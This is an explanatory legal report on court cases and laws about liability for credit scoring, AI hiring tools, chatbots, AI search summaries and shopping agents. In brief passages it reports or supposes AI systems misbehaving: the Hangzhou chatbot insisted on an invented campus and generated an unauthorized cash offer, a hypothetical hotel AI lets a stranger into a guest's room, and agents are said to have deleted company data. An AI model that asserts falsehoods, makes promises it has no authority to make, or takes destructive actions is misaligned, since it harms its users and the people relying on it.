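1. The regulation does not define "decision". The judges read the word broadly, as PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* notes, so it can cover the calculation of a probability.
2. The processing was solely automated, because a computer produced the score from personal data.
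3. The score had a significant effect. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case.

The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would lack the information to explain it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by buying scores from somebody else. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, as well as the lender, must now comply.

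The ruling applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score, in the court's words as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. This condition is the ruling's main weakness. The same score can count as a decision at a bank that uses it as a cutoff, but not at one that weighs it against payslips and savings. The judges set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on the score. Applicants rarely see a lender's internal procedure, and the agency may not know it either.

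Scoring is still lawful, but only under certain conditions, as the Court of Justice's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, and a German statute on scoring was a possible basis for one. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this statute was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice shared those doubts but left the Wiesbaden court to decide. It added that a national law may not fix in advance how to balance an agency's interests against an individual's, a limit that Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* emphasizes.

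### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a company must explain

The SCHUFA ruling made a scoring company responsible for explaining its score but left open how much it had to reveal. A dispute over a phone contract settled that question. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

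CK went to the Austrian data protection authority. A court later found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision, or at least by not justifying why it withheld that information, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. Vienna's city administration, which had to enforce the judgment, thought the company had already told her enough. She challenged the city's position, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what an adequate explanation would contain.

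The judges ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The description must be brief and in plain language, so that the person can understand the decision and challenge it. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* summarizes this as a duty to explain the algorithm without handing it over. A complex formula would not satisfy the duty, because most people could not use it.

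Suppose the agency marks down a customer who has moved house three times in two years. It could tell her which of her data it used and that she would have passed if she had moved only once, but sending her several pages of equations would not comply. The court thought it might be enough to show how a change in the data would have changed the result. From the agency's answer, she could discover that it had confused her with another person of the same name.

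A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access and decides how much to release. An Austrian provision generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret, but datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that such a blanket rule conflicts with EU law. Authorities now have the added work of examining scoring models case by case, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further disputes about when and how they should do it.

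The right to an explanation does not include a right to the contract, so an operator can clearly explain its reasons to CK and still refuse her, as long as those reasons are lawful.

### What lawmakers did with the two rulings

The German government responded to the SCHUFA ruling within two months. In February 2024 it proposed replacing the doubtful provision with one that would have expressly allowed agencies to create scores but barred them from using home addresses, names or data from social networks. The governing coalition collapsed that November for unrelated reasons, and the bill lapsed when voters elected a new parliament in February 2025.

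The EU had already legislated on part of the problem in a consumer credit directive adopted in October 2023, two months before the ruling. The directive has applied since November 20, 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for a human to intervene, explain the assessment and review it. The processing need not be solely automated, so the borrower keeps this right even if a clerk is involved. The right covers only loans, so it would not have helped CK with a phone contract.

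In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed loosening the limits on automated decisions. Its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital rules, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would make it easier for an online lender to defend full automation. The change would not reverse the SCHUFA ruling, because it would leave the court's broad reading of "decision" alone. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve the proposal.

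### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people who suspect that an automated system rejected them unfairly have relied on older anti-discrimination laws. The leading case concerns Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to receive and sort job applications.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree who says he has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and that every employer rejected him. One job was work he was already doing at the same company as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

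His main argument relies on disparate impact, the rule that a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without a good reason, even if nobody intended this. Software trained on data about a company's existing staff might give higher scores to people who resemble them, and so mark down older applicants without using their dates of birth.

Workday replied that federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected part of that defense in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent"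 of an employer, and she held that Workday could be such an agent.

### An agent in law and an AI agent

An AI agent is software, but in law an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, known as the principal. For example, a letting agent may sign a lease for a landlord. The software that sorted Mobley's applications cannot be an agent in the legal sense, so Lin's ruling is about the company, Workday.

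In contract disputes, the principal is usually liable under agency law for what the agent did. Under Lin's reading of the discrimination statutes, the agent is also directly liable. She relied on appeals courts in other regions, which had held that a company counts as an employer when an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as hiring or firing. In one of those cases, a benefits administrator used life-expectancy tables that gave men larger payments than women.

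For this purpose Lin saw no difference between a company whose staff read résumés and a company whose software does. Otherwise, she reasoned, an outside recruiter could escape discrimination law by writing its methods into a program and selling that. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers using it. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be responsible for this intentional discrimination.

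Her ruling does not cover all software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing. The same goes for an email service that delivers the rejections. According to Mobley, Workday differs because its tools recommend some candidates and reject others.

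This line will be hard to draw for general-purpose AI models. An employer might paste 300 résumés into a chatbot and ask for the best ten. The model would help choose, as Workday's tools allegedly do, but its developer never agreed to screen applicants. Under Lin's reasoning, a court would have to decide whether the employer had delegated hiring to the developer or had only bought a general-purpose tool.

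### The collective action of 2025

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants that they could join his age claim. Applicants must opt in to this collective action, whereas a class action normally includes everyone affected unless they opt out. The claim covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

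Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that if the group was large, it was because Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of widespread discrimination.

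Workday also argued that it does not recommend candidates. Its Candidate Skills Match tool compares a résumé with a job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend, even if a recruiter made the final choice. She and the Court of Justice both rejected the idea that a company avoids responsibility because it only advises. But the European test depends on how heavily the lender relied on the score, whereas Lin allowed a single collective regardless of how much weight each employer gave Workday's ratings.

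Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the standard at this stage was deliberately low. Mobley needed to show only a plausible common policy, and he supported it with statements from four other applicants. The order let the parties collect more evidence, after which Workday could ask the judge to break up the group.

### What the judge has decided, and what she has only let proceed

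Lin has ruled on the case several times since, including in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026) and June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

| Ruling | Allowed to proceed | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Disparate impact claims over race, age and disability, with Workday as the employers' agent | Intentional discrimination; Workday as an employment agency; a California claim, with permission to amend |
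| May 2025 | Notice to applicants aged 40 and over | None |
| March 2026 | Age claims by people who applied for jobs but were never employees | California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend |
| June 2026 | Amended California claims, including those of applicants in other states; a claim that the software penalizes signs of illness, such as gaps in employment | A claim for Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds |

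No court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy. Lin has decided questions of law, such as whether a vendor can be an agent. A jury or judge would still have to find that Workday was in fact an agent and that its tools caused the rejections. The 1:50 a.m. email suggests automation, but an employer may have set a simple rule, such as a required certificate, that rejected Mobley without any AI, which would put Workday in the position of the spreadsheet maker.

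Judge Lin's rulings are persuasive but not binding on other judges, and some disagree with her about age discrimination claims. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. The appeals court above Lin could agree with those two courts, which would remove the basis for the collective action.

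### Workday's case

After having a chance to test Mobley's evidence, Workday asked Lin on November 10, 2026 to dissolve the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to turn the other claims into class actions, which they had made earlier that autumn (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). In the filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

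Workday argues that there is no single system for a court to judge. Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Recruiters at each employer then decide whom to reject, so Workday says a court would have to examine each job opening separately to determine whether the employer had delegated anything. For most of the 15,000, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

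Workday also notes that the plaintiffs described the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. If the AI were causing the rejections, one would expect the outcomes to differ. This is a serious point, but most job applications fail, so accounts of individual rejections would look much alike even if the software shifted the odds. Detecting a bias would require comparing success rates for older and younger applicants.

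Nobody has produced those rates. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the parties exchanged does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute. Workday says its tools look only at job qualifications and do not identify race, age or disability. This defense is stronger against an accusation of deliberate bias than against one of disparate impact, which depends on results. It also means that the company has no existing record that could prove or disprove the accusation.

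Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she dissolves the collective, each of the 15,000 would have to sue alone over jobs that may not pay enough to justify a lawyer's fees.

### State rules

California has written the idea of the vendor as agent into its regulations. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination rules have defined an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system, and have treated that agent as an employer. The state's Civil Rights Council proposed the rules in May 2024, two months before Lin's ruling in Mobley's case, so the ruling did not prompt them. They are closer to a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, in a case that did not involve AI, that a company conducting medical checks on job applicants could be directly liable for asking discriminatory questions.

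Other states have focused on employers. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that, since October 1, 2026, has barred employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by pointing to their use of automated hiring technology. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but does not have to. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required reasonable care from developers as well as deployers, but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect.

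State law and private lawsuits matter more because the federal government has pulled back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

A newer lawsuit asks a court to treat hiring scores much as European courts treat credit scores. In January 2026 applicants in California sued Eightfold AI, alleging that it gathered information about them from unverified outside sources and ranked them by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge. They rely on consumer reporting law, which lets people see the files that credit agencies keep on them and dispute errors. If the court agrees that this law covers hiring scores, applicants could demand their scores without first proving that the software was biased.

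## The Air Canada chatbot ruling and its successors, 2022 to 2026

In February 2024, Jake Moffatt won a small claim against Air Canada with the help of a screenshot of a mistake by its chatbot. Customers can see a chatbot's mistakes in writing, whereas rejected job applicants never see the scores that may have ruled them out. Lawyers and lawmakers have cited Moffatt's case ever since, often inaccurately.

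### What the chatbot answered

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people traveling because a close relative has died. According to the screenshot quoted by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

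The chatbot's answer was wrong, but the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to the correct policy on another page of the airline's website. Under that policy, the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative estimated the bereavement fare at about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars until the Munich case below). There is no evidence that they discussed claiming the fare later. Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the reduction on November 17, a day before flying home. The airline refused and did not change its decision during three months of emails. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

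### The five elements of the claim

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Moffatt had not named a legal rule, so Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

1. Duty of care. Air Canada owed one to Moffatt as its customer, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
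2. An untrue or misleading statement. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy, and the airline had already admitted that the words were misleading.
3. Carelessness. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline replied that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers answered that it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other.
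4. Reasonable reliance. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part of the website was right.
5. Loss caused by the reliance. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and then pursued it just as the chatbot had described.

The finding of carelessness has the weakest support. Rivers had no evidence of whether or how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. He inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation for it, which in practice comes close to strict liability. An airline with test records and a log of corrections could have contested the finding more strongly. Five days after the decision, Steve Hedley, a private-law scholar, told a mailing list of colleagues that it was low-level and analyzed the problem superficially, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

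### How the award came to $812.02

Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. For Moffatt, that meant the difference between the price paid and the price with a bereavement fare. Air Canada was best placed to prove what that fare was but offered no evidence, so Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the $380 figure from the phone call. He rejected Moffatt's view that $380 was the full price, because taxes and airport charges would have been added.

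| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | $695.00 | $681.00 | $1,376.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 | $129.24 |
| Tax | $37.86 | $97.26 | $135.12 |
| **Total paid** | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
| Bereavement fare | $380.00 | $380.00 | $760.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 | $129.24 |
| Tax on the lower fare | $22.11 | $58.13 | $80.24 |
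| **Total with the discount** | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |
| **Difference** | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 |

Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88, which is $20 less than his own figures add up to. He made two $10 addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, when he put the total paid at $1,630.36 and the discounted price of the first flight at $474.23. He added $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

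### What the popular version gets wrong

Almost every part of the popular account of the Air Canada case is wrong or unproven. In that account, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a court rejected the argument and made the airline pay for an AI's hallucination.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline's actual argument was broader, because it would also have freed the airline from liability for mistakes by human staff.

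Nobody told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many customer-service chatbots at the time picked from prewritten answers, so an employee may have written the incorrect answer in advance. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, called the ruling an incremental step in a body of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The step was smaller if Air Canada's chatbot was also pre-programmed.

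Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the published conditions for its domestic flights. Rivers rejected this defense because the airline had described the conditions without producing them. He did not decide whether such conditions could protect an airline, so one that submitted the relevant conditions might do better. A scholar on Hedley's mailing list soon asked what the conditions were and whether they would survive a challenge by a consumer.

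Finally, the ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, and binds no other judge.

### How the case reached California

California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), the staff analysis written before the bill's hearing, reproduces Rivers's paragraph about the separate legal entity in full, though it attributes the paragraph to "a Canadian court". Rivers had written that Air Canada's responsibility for its website "should be obvious", and the staff borrowed the word, describing the bill as an attempt to codify the "obvious".

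In June 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) presented the case as an example of a defendant trying to blame its AI. It relied on a BBC report that the airline itself "said" the chatbot was a separate legal entity. By the tribunal's account, the airline had never made that argument in those words.

Moffatt's case probably did not produce the law. A children's advocacy group and a group concerned with social media sponsored the bill, and Krell, the Assembly member who wrote it, stressed the harm that AI on social media does to young people. Assembly staff thought nobody in California had tried the defense and that it would probably fail if someone did. The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1. The case gave the bill's supporters a short, slightly comic example of a principle that few legislators disputed.

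### What AB 316 leaves open

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read AB 316 as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved. That evidence can bear on what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was also to blame. Senate staff answered that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case. On September 2, 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the governor signed it on October 13. AGORA's *California AB 316*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the arguments that defendants kept, which cover causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

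Suppose a hotel's AI system unlocks a guest's room for a stranger and the guest's laptop disappears. The hotel cannot plead that the system opened the door on its own initiative. It can still argue:

- that the laptop was stolen by the pool, so the unlocked door made no difference;
- that no reasonable hotel would have expected the system to accept the stranger's request;
- that the company that built the system knew of the flaw and hid it, and should bear part of the loss.

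The argument about what a reasonable hotel would have expected is hard to separate from the banned defense that the AI system acted by itself, especially when the system did something strange. Assembly staff had quoted a colleague's view that the bill was meant to shut out claims that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text lets defendants bring evidence on foreseeability. The staff also wondered whether the owner of a rogue AI might argue that it had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes argue about employees. Judges will have to decide whether that argument counts as the banned defense.

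The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The statute also covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A chatbot that matches keywords to prewritten replies might fall outside that definition, so the law might not have applied to Air Canada's chatbot.

### Google's summary and the Munich publisher

Moffatt was a customer who had spoken to the chatbot, whereas the injured party in the German case was a company that a search engine's AI had described to other people.

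In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and shows with its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" after the shop's name. The summary opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised victims what to do. The first source it linked to was a law firm's article about other companies, which did not mention the publisher.

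The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a similar summary appeared. On February 24 Google asked for more information. At some point the summaries changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

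On May 28 Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted the publisher and a subsidiary an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the claims. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The court awarded no damages, because the publishers had asked only for an order to stop. It refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector. The court found that this claim was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and that the publishers had not shown it to be false.

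### Whose words are they?

Under the German Civil Code, someone whose rights are being infringed can demand, without proving fault, that the "disturber" stop. A direct disturber causes the infringement, while an indirect disturber contributes to someone else's. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice classed search engines as indirect disturbers, which meant they had to act only after learning of an obvious violation on a page they linked to. Google argued that this rule also covered its summaries.

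The Munich judges disagreed and held Google liable as a direct disturber. Their reasoning, in the German text published as LG München I (2026), rests on several points:

- The summary presented its findings in its own words and its own order, and answered the question with a yes.
- None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the dubious companies, so the claim was new.
- Google chose to offer the feature, and only Google can influence its algorithms. It can compare a summary with the sources without contacting anyone.
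- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
- If Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had not made the claim.

Google also argued that users know they cannot trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The judges compared the summary to a magazine cover, whose publisher is responsible for the headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. They gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, since an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction.

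Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling does not settle when Google must start checking its summaries. The judges thought a duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources. They did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of recent rulings, suggests this may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship, because it affects how they must handle every complaint.

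The summary had changed by the time of the judgment, and Google argued that there was nothing left to forbid. The judges replied that the system writes a new summary for each search, and that Google could not rule out the old claims returning. A company can permanently delete a false sentence from a web page, but it can only make a false claim in generated text less likely. In June Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

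### Berlin reaches the opposite result

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a court of the same rank, dismissed a case about the same type of AI summary. A company in a perfume group had sued under EU trademark law, complaining that when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands, the search engine's AI listed cheap imitations and linked to their sellers.

To infringe a trademark, a company must use it actively in its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found that the search company had not done so, reasoning that it did not steer what the summary contained and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

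The two results are compatible. The Berlin case turned on a narrow test for using a trademark, and the sellers really had compared their perfumes with the famous ones on their own websites. The Munich summary contained accusations that no website had made. The two courts' views on control are harder to reconcile, since the Munich judges stressed that Google alone could influence the algorithms. Grünecker favors the Berlin approach and argues that treating every generated answer as the company's own statement could lead search companies to suppress too much. That risk is real, but it is a weaker objection to an order about false accusations that Google could have checked against a handful of links.

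### The Hangzhou promise

Mr. Liang had stronger words to rely on than Moffatt did, but his claim against a Chinese chatbot company failed. The chatbot had offered him 100,000 yuan in a conversation that Sixth Tone dates to June 2025. It had invented a university campus and kept stating that the campus existed. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, it generated the offer while Liang was disputing the answer, and acknowledged the error only when he gave it the university's official admissions information. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did.

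The judges asked whether the offer could count as the company's own. According to CTILS, they ruled out treating the chatbot as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The offer could then be the company's only if the company had used the chatbot as a tool to pass on a decision it had already made, for example by programming it to offer money for wrong answers. The judges found no sign of this. Like the Singapore judges in the Quoine case, they looked for a human intention behind the machine's output.

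In their view, Liang could not reasonably rely on the offer because the output of generative AI is uncertain and probabilistic. This reasoning has the awkward consequence that the less reliable a chatbot is, the harder it is to hold its owner to what it generates.

The judges required proof of fault for the harm claim, partly because they feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. They thought the company could not technically check every answer from a general chatbot, which receives questions on every subject. The company had passed the state's security assessment and showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The judges would have been stricter about illegal content. They also stressed that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

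Other Chinese courts have held AI platforms responsible for contributing to copyright infringement. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes rulings against platforms that let users upload images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, to train models that then produced lookalikes. She concludes that Chinese courts expect more of a company that controls the output and profits from it.

### Why Moffatt won and Mr. Liang lost

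The two cases ended differently mostly because their facts differed. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about its own company's prices, which the airline set and could easily have checked, while the Chinese chatbot answered one about somebody else's campus. Moffatt bought two tickets because of the answer, but Liang discovered the error and lost nothing by it. The Chinese company also proved that it had taken precautions, whereas Air Canada offered no evidence of any.

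The claims also differed. Moffatt needed to show only that the airline had carelessly let its chatbot give false information, not that the chatbot had made a binding promise. If Liang had made that kind of claim in Vancouver, he would probably have failed because he had no loss. Moffatt might also have won in Hangzhou, because an airline that sets up a chatbot to explain its fares is much closer to using it as a tool to make its own statements.

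The courts disagree more deeply about warnings. The Hangzhou judges relied on the notices the company had placed on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the conversation. The Munich judges found no hint in Google's summary that its content might be unreliable, but a notice might not have protected Google from liability, since they also held that being able to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it. A chatbot's user can read a warning and decide how far to trust the answer. The Munich publisher was not using the service, and its customers could have read a warning and still gone elsewhere.

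## AI agents that shop and write code for their users, 2025 to 2026

AI agents can place orders or delete a company's files, often with their user's own passwords, whereas Air Canada's chatbot could only give a customer wrong information. By late 2026, such agents had led to an important appeals court ruling in a dispute between a store and an agent's developer, and to two well-known losses of business data that ended in apologies.

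### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks such as shopping. For example, a shopper can ask it to find running shoes under $80.

| Step | Where it happens | Contact with Amazon's servers? |
|---|---|---|
| The browser requests a search page from Amazon and displays it | Shopper's computer | Yes |
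| The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity with the shopper's request | Shopper's computer | No |
| Perplexity's servers analyze the screenshot and send back an instruction, such as to click on the third result | Perplexity's servers | No |
| The Assistant clicks, and the browser requests the next page | Shopper's computer | Yes |

The cycle repeats until the task is done. The Assistant needs both the shopper's request and Perplexity's instructions to work. The judges who later ruled on the case found the clearest account of this system in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others.

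Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognize and block it. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated October 31, Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon also tried to block the Assistant by technical means and sued in November 2025 after that failed.

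### The word "access"

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and on a similar California statute. The federal law creates crimes but also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had;
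3. obtained information by doing so;
4. obtained it from a computer the law protects;
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Most earlier lawsuits were about authorization. In the leading Supreme Court case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a license plate. His department's policy forbade this, but the Court held that he had not broken the anti-hacking law because he was entitled to use the database. The justices treated access as entering a computer system or a part of it, and warned that a broader reading of the law would make criminals of ordinary people who break rules about computer use.

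In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the shoppers had the right to access their own accounts, so whether Perplexity had broken the law depended on whether it was also accessing them.

### The March 2026 injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make before trial if the claimant is likely to win. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In that case, a rival social media company had kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'.

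Judge Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorization after receiving the letter, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), though she called the question a close one. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents there and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, so *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) says it "would have" kept the Assistant off Amazon.

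### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which was the first by a federal appeals court on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The judges found that only the shopper's browser, not Perplexity's own servers, communicated with Amazon's servers. They also rejected the idea that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. "It is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers," Smith wrote, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry by Perplexity.

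The Assistant itself could not be the intruder either. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges regarded the Assistant, however advanced, as "a tool, not a person". That phrase attracted attention, but it could not have decided the case alone, because "whoever" includes companies such as Perplexity. Perplexity escaped because of how its system was built.

The judges distinguished two earlier cases. In Power Ventures, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. In 2022, a trial judge had declined to hold BrandTotal, the maker of a browser extension, liable for passively collecting data that Facebook had already sent to a user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but Perplexity's servers likewise had no direct contact with the site.

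Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity's access was a crime, a shopper who asked the Assistant for shoes might be guilty of aiding it.

The California claim failed for the same reason. The state defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*), but the judges thought the statute was aimed at the person who accesses a system or causes the access, and that this was still the shopper. This reasoning looks less secure than the reasoning on the federal claim, since Perplexity's instructions plausibly help cause each click. The question of who causes the access also matters outside shopping, because California has invoked its computer-access law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

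Finally, the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product for a shopper. The judges thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### Who entered is not the same as who pays

The judges decided only who "accesses" Amazon under two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence available before a trial. They did not decide that users are liable for whatever their agents do. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims in tort, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

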